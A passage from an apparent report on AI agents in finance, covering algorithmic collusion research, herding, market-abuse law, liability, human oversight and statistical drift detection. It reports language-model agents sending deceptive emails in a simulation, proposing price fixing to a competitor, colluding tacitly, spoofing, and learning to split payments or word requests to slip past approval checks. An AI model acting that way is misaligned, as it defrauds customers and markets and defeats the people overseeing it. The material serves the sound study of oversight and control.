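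If financial pressure causes deception, agents with falling revenue should have sent more of these emails. The researchers detected no link. The odds of a misaligned email were 0.85 times as high when revenue was falling, but the 95% interval of 0.28 to 2.45 is too wide to rule out either a large reduction in the odds or more than a doubling.

Two other conditions were linked to misaligned emails. The odds of such an email were 1.58 times as high when stock was low, and 1.65 times as high when the same competitor had recently sent a misaligned email. The link with low stock was weaker when other AI models judged the emails. The link with competitors' emails could matter in markets where agents negotiate, because one dishonest agent might make others less honest. But both are associations in a simulation, and the researchers do not claim that either condition caused the emails.

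The results of the GPT-4 test and the vending simulation are compatible. A message that the company may fail also gives a model information about the kind of situation it is in, whereas a falling revenue figure is one number among many, and an agent may not check it. It is therefore worth testing the wording of a manager's messages as well as the agent's financial results.

### High prices without an agreement

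Sellers can collude without communicating. They can keep prices high if each expects the others to punish a price cut.

Suppose two sellers each earn $100 a day at a high price and $60 a day at the competitive one. A seller that undercuts its rival earns $150 for one day, after which the rival cuts its price too and both earn $60. Let δ be the value today of a dollar earned tomorrow. Keeping the high price is worth more if

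100/(1 − δ) ≥ 150 + 60δ/(1 − δ)

which is true when δ is at least 0.56. A patient seller leaves the price alone, and a very impatient one takes the $150.

Collusion is harder to sustain with more competitors. If n firms sell identical products and one of them can briefly take the whole market by undercutting, collusion can last only if δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a paper on pricing by different language models, notes that laboratory experiments with people confirm the pattern.

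Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether algorithms could learn to collude by themselves in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two Q-learning agents repeatedly chose from 15 prices. Each agent's only input was the prices both had set in the previous round, and its reward was its own profit. The agents could not send each other messages and were not instructed to cooperate.

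The researchers measured the result as

Δ = (π − πₙ)/(πₘ − πₙ)

where π is the average profit, πₙ is the profit under competition and πₘ is the profit if the two acted as a monopoly. Δ is 0 for full competition and 1 for perfect collusion. It was typically between 0.7 and 0.9. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price, the other responded with a cut of its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This is the pattern of punishment that would make undercutting unprofitable.

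### From pricing to trading

A similar logic applies to traders who have the same valuable information. Suppose two funds know that a share is worth more than its price. If both buy aggressively, the price rises quickly and little profit remains. They can divide a larger profit if both buy slowly, but the share then stays underpriced for longer.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied this case in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* by replacing the informed traders in a standard market model with Q-learning agents. The agents earned more than they would have under competition, without any agreement or communication between them. The paper identifies two ways this happened.

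In the first, the agents learned to trade cautiously and to punish a rival that seemed, from the price, to have traded too much. This works only if an agent can infer its rival's behaviour from prices, which it can't do when other traders' random orders move them a lot.

The second mechanism needs no punishment. When an aggressive trade loses money through bad luck, the agent lowers its estimate of that action's value and stops trying it. It then gets no new results to correct the low estimate, whereas it does correct estimates that are too high, because it keeps choosing those actions and seeing the results. If all the agents learn with this bias, they all trade too cautiously, and their joint profit rises.

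This second route is awkward for regulators. Other investors face less accurate prices, even though the agents have no strategy for enforcing collusion and a better learning method might remove the problem.

### Objections about speed and realism

The agents in Calvano and colleagues' study needed roughly 850,000 rounds to settle on their prices. A shop that changed its price once a day would take more than 2,300 years to complete that many rounds. A trading agent that acted every second would take about 36 trading days, although few markets stay the same for that long.

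Developers could shorten the wait by training agents in a simulator. But Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) found in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* that collusion broke down when agents met rivals from outside their training run. If two firms train their agents separately, the agents may therefore compete normally, at least at first.

Another objection is that many high prices in such experiments come from poor learning. An agent that has barely explored low prices may never discover that undercutting is profitable. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites evidence that prices can become competitive if the algorithm also learns from the profits it would have made at other prices. This supports the objection, but customers could still pay high prices if firms use algorithms that learn only from the prices they actually charged.

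The best evidence from a real market, summarised in the same paper, comes from German towns with two competing petrol stations. Margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. That would be expected if the programs affected each other, but it doesn't show whether they had learned to punish price cuts or simply reacted faster than people.

Language models weaken the objection about speed because they start with knowledge of pricing. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses the best-known study, in which Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer let language models set prices in a repeated market. GPT-4 agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, without being told to collude.

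In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models in markets with two or three sellers. Some kept prices above the competitive level. The most collusive model's reasoning included an explicit cooperative aim. The model whose reasoning best matched the structure of its decisions also kept prices high with both two and three sellers, so a close match does not guarantee competitive prices.

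Agents can also divide a market instead of raising prices directly. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier simulation in which firms run by language models sold several products and remembered past rounds. Without exchanging messages, the firms came to specialise in different products, leaving each facing less competition.

Most of these experiments use similar agents with similar information. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) studies agents that differ, using the open model DeepSeek-R1. In its pricing model, a difference in patience undermines collusion because the less patient agent has more to gain from undercutting. In the example above, a seller with a δ of 0.5 would cut its price however patient its rival was. Unequal access to past prices has a similar effect. Real trading firms differ in both ways, so the results for identical agents probably overstate the risk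 of collusion.

When agents can write to each other, some propose collusion outright. In the vending simulation, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to a competitor that they both charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. About a fifth of the misaligned emails involved collusion. These messages are easier to detect than silent coordination, and they create much greater legal risk.

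### Selling at the same time

Agents can also move a market together without punishing, deceiving or noticing each other. Xia and colleagues warn that similar training data may lead language-model agents to adopt similar strategies. If thousands of them draw the same conclusion from the same headline, they will trade in the same direction at the same time.

Suppose 20,000 agents each place a $5,000 order in a share with a daily volume of $1 billion and a daily volatility of 2%. One order moves the price by about 0.004%, according to the square-root formula for market impact. If each agent is independently as likely to buy as to sell, most orders cancel out. The typical difference between purchases and sales is about $700,000, enough to move the price by about 0.045%. If all the agents sell, their orders total $100 million and the price falls by about 0.53%, nearly 12 times as much.

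The fall may then trigger more sales if many of the agents have saved a note to sell after a loss of half a percent. The agents in Wang's replay of the 2020 crash sold heavily without contact with each other, and in a live market their sales would have made the fall worse.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) points out that such trading can look like manipulation. If many similar agents place and cancel orders on one side of the market, they create a false impression of demand, much as a spoofer does. Every order is real, however, unlike faked trades between a manipulator's own accounts. The paper's backtest did not include the agents' own effect on prices, so the results can't show how many agents it would take to start a crash.

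Remedies for collusion would do little here. Banning communication between agents has no effect if they never communicated, and there is no plan for investigators to find. Greater variety among models and instructions would help more, but it is difficult to achieve when only a few companies make the strongest models. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, identifies this reliance on shared models as a cause of herding.

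### Laws that depend on intent

The US Commodity Exchange Act defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Under the CFTC's guidance, reckless trading is not a spoofing violation. Byrd concludes that accidental spoofing by a learning agent may therefore fall outside the ban. A separate CFTC rule against manipulation covers reckless conduct, so the firm running the agent could still be liable.

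Byrd's agent shows why it is hard to attribute intent to a learning agent. In certain situations it estimated that cancelling an order would earn the most reward, but nothing in its estimates represents a wish to mislead anyone. One could call the pattern intent because the agent reliably places orders that it later cancels, or one could say that only people can have the intent the law refers to. Shkolnikov's results suggest that a language model's written reasoning would not settle the question either, since it may repeat a motive from the prompt.

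In practice, investigators would look at the people responsible for the agent. Suppose its owner sees after a week that it has cancelled 98% of its large orders just after selling, and leaves it running because it is profitable. That decision is evidence of intent, whether or not the agent itself can have intent. The agent might also keep notes, and an owner who had read one such as "large bids raise the price before a sale" would find it hard to claim not to have known what the agent was doing.

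A law can avoid part of the problem by focusing on effects. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. An authority can apply this to an agent without proving intent. But honest trading can also give misleading signals, as in the example of the 20,000 agents, so the authority needs a way to separate unlucky conduct from abuse.

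Insider trading by an agent raises the question of who knew the inside information. Under US Rule 10b5-1, a trade generally counts as based on inside information if the person making it was aware of that information. A firm can defend itself by showing that the individual who made the decision was unaware of the information and that the firm had reasonable policies to prevent such trades. If an agent read the information in an email and placed the order, there may be no individual who made the decision, and it is unclear how a court would apply the defence.

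Competition law also has a gap, because US and EU bans on price fixing require an agreement or some other form of coordination between firms. Two Q-learning agents that settle on high prices have made no agreement, and parallel pricing alone is usually legal. If one seller emails another proposing a price of $3.00 for water and the other accepts, the exchange is much closer to an ordinary cartel, even if programs wrote both messages.

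### Who is liable

An agent can't pay a fine or go to prison, so liability has to fall on a person or a company, starting with the firm that trades. Manabat notes that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, requires them to maintain reasonable supervision, including of AI systems. A broker can breach that duty without intending any manipulation, so it is more practical to base a case on supervision than on the agent's motives.

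Under the law of Delaware, where many US companies are registered, shareholders can also sue directors who failed to oversee a serious risk. Such claims are hard to win, but a board that let an agent trade without any monitoring would have a weak defense.

The model supplier's responsibility is much less clear. The supplier may have trained the harmful tendency into the model, but the trading firm chose the agent's goal, its tools and the pressure it worked under. A self-learning agent may also have developed the harmful behaviour after both companies last tested it. A contract can divide the cost between them, but the trading firm still has its duties to regulators.

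When Manabat's article appeared in May 2026, no US insider-trading statute or Securities and Exchange Commission rule was aimed specifically at AI, and no misaligned agent was known to have committed insider trading outside a test. The absence of known cases is only mildly reassuring, since insider trading by an agent could go unnoticed. The researchers in the Apollo experiment knew which trade to examine because they had planted the tip, while a real compliance officer would see only a profitable purchase and a plausible explanation.

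Manabat recommends that financial firms adopt specific policies for AI and insider trading instead of relying on their general ones. One useful policy would be to deny the trading agent access to confidential information about deals such as mergers, so that it can't trade on that information. This would protect the firm without anyone having to decide what the agent intended.

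## Human oversight: permissions, approvals and shutdown

Denying a trading agent access to merger news protects a firm even when nobody is watching the agent. Most other forms of oversight depend on a person noticing a problem, understanding it and acting in time to prevent a loss.

The Financial Stability Board's June draft describes three forms of human oversight. In human-in-the-loop oversight, a person approves each action. In human-on-the-loop oversight, the agent acts and a person can intervene. In human-in-command oversight, a senior person decides how much the agent may do alone, sets its boundaries and manages its overall effect on the firm. A kill switch halts an agent or restricts what it can do, and can involve a complete shutdown or a gradual handover to staff.

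The Board considers oversight meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Their ability to intervene depends largely on how much time and information they have.

| Form | Time | Information | Authority | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Minutes for every action | The documents behind the action | To refuse it | Credit for errors caught as well as for speed |
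| On the loop | Free to respond when an alert arrives | Alerts and recent actions | To override or pause the agent | No blame for a reasonable false alarm |
| In command | Days, before deployment and at each review | Test results, losses and incidents | To set limits or withdraw the agent | Responsibility for losses as well as savings |
| Kill switch | Seconds or minutes | Current orders, payments and positions | To stop the agent without asking first | Protection if the stop proves unnecessary |

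Firms can easily give employees an incentive not to stop an agent when they should. Suppose a trading agent starts behaving oddly. Stopping it for the day would cost $20,000 in lost profit, while letting it run carries a 5% chance of losing $1 million. The expected loss from letting it run is $50,000, so the firm should want it stopped. But 19 times out of 20, the employee who stops it will appear to have thrown away $20,000, and an employee who expects blame for that will wait for more evidence.

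### How much people can review

Suppose a payment company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 500 hours, a day's work for about 70 people. Checking only the riskiest 2%, or 200 actions, would take 10 hours, which two people could manage.

The value of that saving depends on how well the company can tell which actions are risky. The table assumes that 20 of the 10,000 actions are wrong.

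| What people check | Hours a day | Wrong actions they see |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 500 | 20 |
| Riskiest 2%, if the ranking picks out 80% of wrong actions | 10 | 16 |
| Riskiest 2%, if it picks out 20% | 10 | 4 |
| A random 2% | 10 | 0.4 |

A ranking built on an agent's past mistakes can slip from the second row to the third as the agent learns new habits. A small random sample is a useful but slow check on the ranking. Reviewing 20 random actions a day takes an hour and would find one wrong action every 25 days on average.

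The Board's draft also describes "AI-in-the-loop" oversight, in which software watches the agents and people respond to its alerts. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* connects this advice to the limits of human review at scale. AI monitoring makes large-scale oversight affordable, but the monitoring model may share the agent's blind spots, just as the leading models shared blind spots in some of the accounting tasks described earlier. Some checks, such as comparing a payment with the supplier's stored bank details, don't need AI.

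### Approval without checking

Full review also encourages rubber-stamping, in which reviewers approve actions without reading them. If one action in 500 is wrong, a reviewer who spends three minutes on each will read for 25 hours, on average, between errors. After a week of correct payments, approving the next one unread saves time and almost never causes trouble, but human-in-the-loop oversight then delays payments without checking them. If she reviewed only the 200 riskiest actions under the better ranking, she would find an error about every 38 minutes, which would give her a reason to keep looking.

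Workload has a similar effect. If one clerk has to check those 200 actions in seven working hours, she has about two minutes for each, but a check takes three.

The Board suggests investigating cases in which people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes. A perfect approval rate is ambiguous because the agent may have been right every time. The firm can test whether a clerk catches mistakes by planting errors, with software in place to stop the planted payments from going out. If she catches 18 of 20, her detection rate is probably near 90%, but if she catches only five, her approval is very weak evidence that a payment is correct.

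An agent's stated reasons for paying may not be its real ones, so it is better to show the clerk the invoice, the purchase order and the stored bank details before the agent's argument.

The Board recommends feedback mechanisms that let an AI system learn from people's decisions to override it. This is sensible for an agent that puts freight charges in the wrong account. But a self-learning agent that gets its feedback from approvals may learn which wording gets a request approved, much as the customer-service agent learned to give refunds for high ratings. Feedback based on whether the payment later proved correct is slower but harder to game.

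### Permissions and triggers for approval

If an agent lacks permission to do most dangerous things, people have more time for difficult cases. The Board's draft recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. For financial transactions, its suggestions include requiring one or two people to approve those above a certain value, and keeping an audit trail of what the agent did. Firms can also deny the agent any access to the payment system, so that a person has to carry out each payment.

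The final guidance of 15 October adds that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval, according to a Reuters report carried by the broadcaster CNA. The Board now describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses.

Value alone is a poor trigger for human review. Suppose the wholesaler has paid its landlord $40,000 a quarter for years, and one in 10,000 such payments is fraudulent, so the expected loss on each is $4. If a $4,180 payment to a newly changed bank account has a 2% chance of being fraudulent, its expected loss is about $84. A rule that sends only payments above $5,000 to the clerk would make her check the rent but let the riskier $4,180 payment through.

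The wholesaler might set permissions like these:

| Action | Permission |
|---|---|
| Read invoices and purchase orders | Free |
| Record an invoice in the ledger | Free, with an overnight check |
| Pay a known supplier up to $5,000 | Free, within a daily total |
| Pay a new supplier or a larger amount | The clerk approves |
| Change a supplier's bank details | The clerk does it after telephoning the supplier |
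| Change its own limits or permissions | Prohibited |

As with trading limits, software outside the model has to enforce the table.

### Why a limit on each payment is not enough

The $5,000 limit caps the size of each mistake but not the number of mistakes. Suppose a fraudster sends false invoices for $4,900 each and the agent pays them. The table compares the loss under the payment limit alone with the loss when the agent also has a daily limit of $25,000.

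| False invoices sent in one day | Limit per payment only | With a daily limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $24,500 | $24,500 |
| 100 | $490,000 | $24,500 |
| 1,000 | $4,900,000 | $24,500 |

A limit of L on each payment does not restrict the number of payments, so n payments can lose up to n × L. A daily limit of C caps the loss at D × C, where D is the number of days before someone notices. Five days of fraud could cost up to $125,000, so the wholesaler may want a weekly limit too.

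The total has to cover everything the agent can commit. If the wholesaler runs four copies of the agent, each with its own daily limit, together they can spend $100,000 a day. Pending payments must also count, or the agent could queue a thousand of them before the first is recorded. The total should also cover invoices the agent has split, because an agent rewarded for finishing jobs quickly could learn to make three payments of $4,000 to avoid the approval needed for one of $12,000.

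In trading, a cap on the amount invested limits the loss only if the agent buys with its own money. An agent that borrows, or sells shares it does not own, can lose more than it invested, so it needs limits on its total positions and on its losses.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router sent millions of unintended orders into the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

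The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012, staff began installing new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one server, and no second technician checked the work.

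When customers' orders arrived with that flag, the eighth server ran Power Peg and kept sending orders to the market after the originals had been filled. Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, totalling 397 million shares. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on order size would probably have let most of the orders through.

When the orders stopped, Knight had unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks. It also had short positions of about $3.15 billion in another 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own. A limit on the difference between the two would have applied to only $350 million, about 5% of the $6.65 billion total.

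The account that collected these positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any software that could block orders. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million within a second. If software had stopped the router then, and the ratio of loss to positions had been the same, Knight would have lost about $140,000. The account also held positions from other sources, so a usable limit might have had to be higher. Knight already had such automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

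Staff had chances to intervene. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails that named the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior employees saw large positions building up. But their monitoring tool did not display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

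Knight also had no procedure for halting the router if it malfunctioned, or for guiding staff in a serious incident. The technology team looked for the cause while the router stayed connected and kept trading. A rehearsed shutdown would have let someone disconnect the router before diagnosing the fault. The necessary controls listed in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, an account of the case by the law firm WilmerHale, include one that halts a system when it behaves abnormally.

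Knight's router, which did not learn from its results, failed because of a change that people had made on known dates and could have checked. An agent that writes and saves its own tools can create the same kind of fault on any working day, with no technician involved.

### What the trading rules cover

Knight paid $12 million in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. The rule applies to brokers with access to an exchange, whether they trade for customers or with their own money. They must have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds. These thresholds limit the cumulative total for each customer and for the broker. The broker must also review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them.

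These duties apply whether a person, a fixed program or a self-learning agent chose the trade, so an agent's orders have to pass the same checks as anyone else's. But the thresholds are meant to protect the broker and the market, so they could allow the agent with the $100,000 portfolio to lose all of it through a series of small, valid orders.

The European Commission's regulation on algorithmic trading, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), requires an investment firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. The EU's markets authority, ESMA, considers this kill function essential, especially when an algorithm does not behave as expected. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order. Otherwise, it might have to cancel all its orders to stop one agent.

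Before deployment, firms have to set limits on the value and number of orders, the positions a strategy may hold, and the number of instruments and trading venues. Every year they have to test whether their controls, including the kill function, can withstand twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

The regulation covers a self-learning agent that places orders for an investment firm, but it fits such an agent badly. A person chosen by senior management must authorise each "substantial update" of a trading algorithm. The firm must also record when any material change to the software was made, what it was, who made it and who approved it. In EvolveTrade, described earlier, another language model changed the agent's instructions every five trading days.

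A firm could treat each rewrite as a substantial update, which a person would have to authorise before the agent used it. Or it could seek authorisation once for the learning procedure and treat the rewrites as normal operation. The article on updates sets no threshold for "substantial" that would determine which reading is correct. The first reading serves the purpose of the rule better, because under the second the firm might have no record of who approved the instructions that led to a loss. However, authorising each rewrite removes much of the speed that makes self-learning attractive.

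The regulation leaves a gap for agents that only recommend trades. The duties to authorise and test apply to algorithms that lead to order execution, and the preamble excludes algorithms whose orders a person carries out by non-automated means. A firm could therefore avoid these duties by having an employee manually enter every trade the agent suggests, even if the employee never rejects one.

Neither set of rules covers the wholesaler, which is not a broker or an investment firm and uses its agent to pay invoices.

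### Stopping an agent that holds positions

The EU kill function cancels unexecuted orders but leaves existing positions in place, and the loss may come from those positions. Knight's $460 million loss arose on positions the firm still held when the orders stopped.

Stopping an agent halfway through a plan can also create a risk that the plan was meant to avoid. Suppose a fund's agent predicts that one oil company's shares will outperform another's. It buys $5 million of the first company's shares and is about to sell short $5 million of the second's, so that a general fall in oil shares would cost the fund little. If someone uses the kill switch between the two trades, the fund is left with the purchase but not the short sale. A 4% fall in both shares then costs it $200,000 that the short sale would have recovered.

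Selling everything is not always safer. A fund might hold $40 million of a share with a daily volume of $1 billion and a daily volatility of 2%. By the square-root formula used earlier, with the constant of 0.842 measured in Tokyo, selling the holding within the day would push the price down by about 0.34%. On average, the fund's shares would sell at about two thirds of that discount, so the sale would cost about $90,000. Keeping the holding until the next day exposes the fund to a typical gain or loss of $800,000. Many funds would accept the cost of selling to avoid that risk. But in a crash, when a fund is most likely to want to stop, selling costs more because volatility is higher and buyers are scarcer.

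| Response | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel waiting orders | Trades not yet made | Every existing position |
| Allow only trades that reduce positions | New risks | Shrinking positions, with the agent still choosing the trades |
| Sell everything at once | Further market losses | The cost of selling quickly |
| Hand over to a trader | The agent's decisions | Positions that the trader has to understand |

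Whether a stopped agent should reduce its own positions depends on why someone stopped it. If its forecasts have become poor, it can probably still be trusted to do this slowly. If an attacker may control it, it should not place any more orders, and a person or a simple program has to take over. A firm needs to decide this in advance and keep someone on duty who can trade the portfolio by hand, a skill that fades if the agent has done the job alone for two years.

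A payments agent is easier to stop, because most invoices can wait a day, but restarting it is risky. Suppose the agent has sent 60 of 100 payments when the clerk stops it, but the ledger shows only 55. If the new run starts from the ledger, it will pay five suppliers twice. The firm can prevent this by comparing the ledger with the bank's records before the agent resumes. Lobstar Wilde's $441,000 transfer, described earlier, also followed a restart that had erased part of the agent's record.

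### Guidance without the force of law

The Financial Stability Board's guidance covers far more of the financial system than the trading rules do, but it is not binding. The June draft presents its 12 practices as a menu from which smaller firms may take only what is relevant, and states that it is not intended to set an international standard. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) describes the final version as a toolkit that firms can tailor to their own risks.

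Voluntary guidance can still affect how supervisors judge a firm. In *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a commentary on the draft, the law firm Skadden expects the practices to influence supervision and advises firms to compare their own governance with them. A bank that let an agent make large payments without any approval would find that choice harder to defend after October 2026.

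National regulators are only beginning to address agents. The UK has no legislation specific to AI and relies on existing law and sector regulators. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates conduct in UK financial services, has published examples of good and poor practice with AI and plans to develop a framework for autonomous agents. Until it does, UK firms must work out for themselves how general duties apply to an agent.

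In its July response to the Board's consultation, the Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large banks and other capital-markets firms, supported a principles-based, technology-neutral approach proportionate to the risk (GFMA, 2026). It opposed turning the Board's practices and case studies into prescriptive requirements, and welcomed the Board's recognition that not adopting AI also carries risks.

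Suppose a regulator required a person to approve every action by an agent above $10,000. The rule would be too strict for an agent that blocks suspected card fraud, since the thief would have the money before anyone approved the block, and too loose for an agent that sends thousands of small transfers. It could also encourage rubber-stamping, because a firm could comply by employing someone to click "approve".

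Other respondents to the consultation thought the draft left out important harms. The consultancy Foveal Risk Advisory objected that the draft treats oversight as a matter of internal control and neglects what happens to a customer's payment rights when an agent acts without authority. It asked the Board to list liability to outsiders as a separate risk. The technology vendor Tokenization Systems pointed out in its *Response to Consultation* that the dominant scheme for settling payments by agents has no chargeback. A principle that firms should correct mistakes therefore does little to help customers whose payments can't be reversed.

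The trading rules suggest a way to resolve much of this disagreement. In both the US and the EU, regulators require firms to have controls but let them choose most of the numbers. A broker, for example, must have a capital threshold but chooses its level. A similar rule for payments could require a cumulative limit, a tested way to stop the agent and a record of who approved what, without fixing a dollar amount. This would avoid most of the problems with the $10,000 rule, but a firm could still set its limits so high that they never applied.

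### Who answers for an agent's acts

The June draft advised firms to adapt their human-resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees", but the Board removed this advice from the final text. Firms should instead recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, as CNA reports.

The comparison with employees was useful in practice because an agent also needs an identity in the firm's systems, access rights that match its job and someone to cancel those rights when the job ends. The draft separately recommends documented identifiers for agents, so firms can do all this without the comparison.

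Comparing an agent to an employee is misleading where oversight depends on motives and character. If an employee has handled money honestly for ten years, her manager has good reason to expect the same next year, and she has a career to lose. An agent has no comparable stake in its job, and a new tool or prompt can change how it behaves. Calling an agent an employee also makes it easier for a manager to blame the agent for mistakes.

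Under the Board's draft, firms and individuals keep ultimate accountability even where machines do most of the monitoring. The EU's trading regulation similarly leaves an investment firm fully responsible for its duties when it buys the software from someone else. One interviewee told Scientific American that people have to take responsibility for agents because people create them and give them their tasks.

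It is harder to decide which people are responsible for a mistaken approval. Suppose a clerk who has two minutes per case approves a fraudulent payment. Her name is on the approval, but her manager set the workload, a director gave the agent access to the payment system, and a developer chose a risk ranking that put the case near the bottom of her list. If the firm blames only the clerk, her replacement will work under the same conditions that made the mistake likely.

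The Board recommends recording who is responsible at each stage of a system's life. It also recommends that staff who did not design the system monitor it, since designers may be slow to see faults in their own work. The EU rules require that risk and compliance staff have enough authority to challenge the traders, and that compliance staff can always reach someone with access to the kill function.

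The wholesaler is too small for a compliance department, but it can still write down who grants the agent's permissions, who approves exceptions, who reviews changes to the agent's notes and tools, and who can stop the agent. In a firm of ten people, one person may hold two or three of these roles. The owner should at least avoid giving all four to an employee whose bonus depends on how many invoices the agent processes.

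## Detecting failure while the agent runs

Naming someone who can stop an agent helps only if that person finds out in time that something is wrong. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that studies advanced AI, defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Self-learning makes this harder because the agent's normal behaviour also changes. If the payments agent starts paying invoices it used to hold, it may have learned about freight charges or adopted a bad rule.

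### Four things to watch

A firm can monitor the agent's inputs, its actions, the results and how the agent itself changes. Each needs its own alarm, because a failure may be visible in only one of them.

| What to watch | Measure | Alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Mix of invoice types, amounts and suppliers | The mix differs sharply from the one in testing | Send unfamiliar invoices to the clerk |
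| Actions | Payments made without looking up an order | A single case, or a rising rate | Hold those payments |
| Results | Wrong payments found in reconciliation | Evidence of a higher error rate passes a threshold | Suspend payments and look for the cause |
| The agent's own changes | Notes, tools, instructions and model version | A change that nobody has approved | Return to the last approved version |

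A common drift test for inputs is the population stability index. It compares the share of cases in each group now (q) with the share in a reference period (p):

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q/p)

Suppose 70% of the wholesaler's invoices used to arrive by email, 25% through a web portal and 5% on paper. This month the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. The three terms are 0.067, 0.009 and 0.208, which add up to 0.28. Credit-scoring teams often treat anything above 0.25 as a large change. Most of the total comes from paper invoices, so the clerk should check some of those first.

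The input test may raise an alarm over paper invoices that the agent can read well, which wastes an hour. A more worrying problem is that the test will miss a harmful note that changes the agent's decisions while the invoices stay the same.

Changes to the agent are easy to detect if the firm holds the files. Software can compare a digital fingerprint of each note, tool and instruction with that of the approved version, which shows that something has changed but not whether the change is harmful. A firm that rents its model may have no model file to compare. The Financial Stability Board describes banks that check suppliers' release notes for unapproved AI features and have contracts requiring suppliers to notify them of changes.

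At a March 2026 meeting held by the Quebec AI institute Mila, staff from about 15 Canadian financial institutions stressed drift detection and continuous adjustment of alarm thresholds, but they had no common framework. Continuous adjustment can hide a gradual rise in errors. If a firm resets "normal" every month to the previous month's error rate, a rise from 0.1% to 1% over a year will look like a series of changes too small to cause alarm. At least one comparison should therefore use a fixed reference.

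### The cumulative-sum test

The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test adds up small pieces of evidence until they justify an alarm. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain the procedure. Applied to an agent whose payment error rate may have risen from 0.1% to 1%, it has four steps:

1. Describe the normal state and the failure. Here they are error rates of 0.1% and 1%.
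2. Score each payment with the logarithm of its probability under the failure divided by its probability in the normal state. A wrong payment scores ln(1%/0.1%), or 2.30. A correct one scores ln(99%/99.9%), or −0.009.
3. Add the score to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it becomes negative: Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + score).
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

A short run of payments might look like this:

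| Event | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 300 correct payments | None, since the total is already zero | 0 |
| Wrong payment | +2.30 | 2.30 |
| 100 correct payments | −0.90 | 1.40 |
| Wrong payment | +2.30 | 3.70 |
| 100 correct payments | −0.90 | 2.80 |
| Wrong payment | +2.30 | 5.10 |

About 254 correct payments offset the effect of one wrong payment on the total. At the normal error rate, errors are roughly 1,000 payments apart, so the total keeps returning to zero, but at one error in 100 payments it climbs. Without the reset, a year at the normal error rate would build up a large negative total, which a new failure would have to cancel before the alarm could sound.

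A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer wait. When false alarms are rare, the average delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln(A)/D

where A is the average number of payments between false alarms. D is the average score per payment after the failure begins, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here it is 1% × 2.30 − 99% × 0.00905, or about 0.0141.

### One day for payment errors, four years for profit

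Suppose the agent makes 1,000 payments a day and its owner will accept one false alarm in 32 years. That is one in about 11.7 million payments, so the threshold is ln(11.7 million), or 16.3. The delay is 16.3/0.0141, or about 1,160 payments, which is less than 1.2 days. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, allowing only one in 1,000 years would raise it to just 1.4 days.

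The Shewhart chart, an older and simpler method that tests each batch separately, does almost as well in this case. Set to raise an alarm on any day with seven or more wrong payments, it would also give a false alarm about once in 33 years, and it would catch the rise to 1% on the first day 87% of the time. CUSUM detects small changes faster. If the error rate rose only to 0.3%, the daily rule would take about 30 days on average to detect it, while a CUSUM test designed for that rise would take about 13.

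For a trading agent whose Sharpe ratio falls from 1 to 0, the wait is much longer. Zhang, Rodosthenous and Hadjiliadis (2014), in *Robustness of the N-CUSUM stopping rule in a Wiener disorder problem*, give the standard formulas for a signal that arrives continuously:

average time to a false alarm = (2/μ²) × (e^ν − ν − 1)

average delay = (2/μ²) × (e^−ν + ν − 1)

Here ν is the threshold and μ is the size of the change relative to the noise. When time is measured in years, μ is the fall in the yearly Sharpe ratio, which is 1.

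| Threshold | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 years | 0.7 years |
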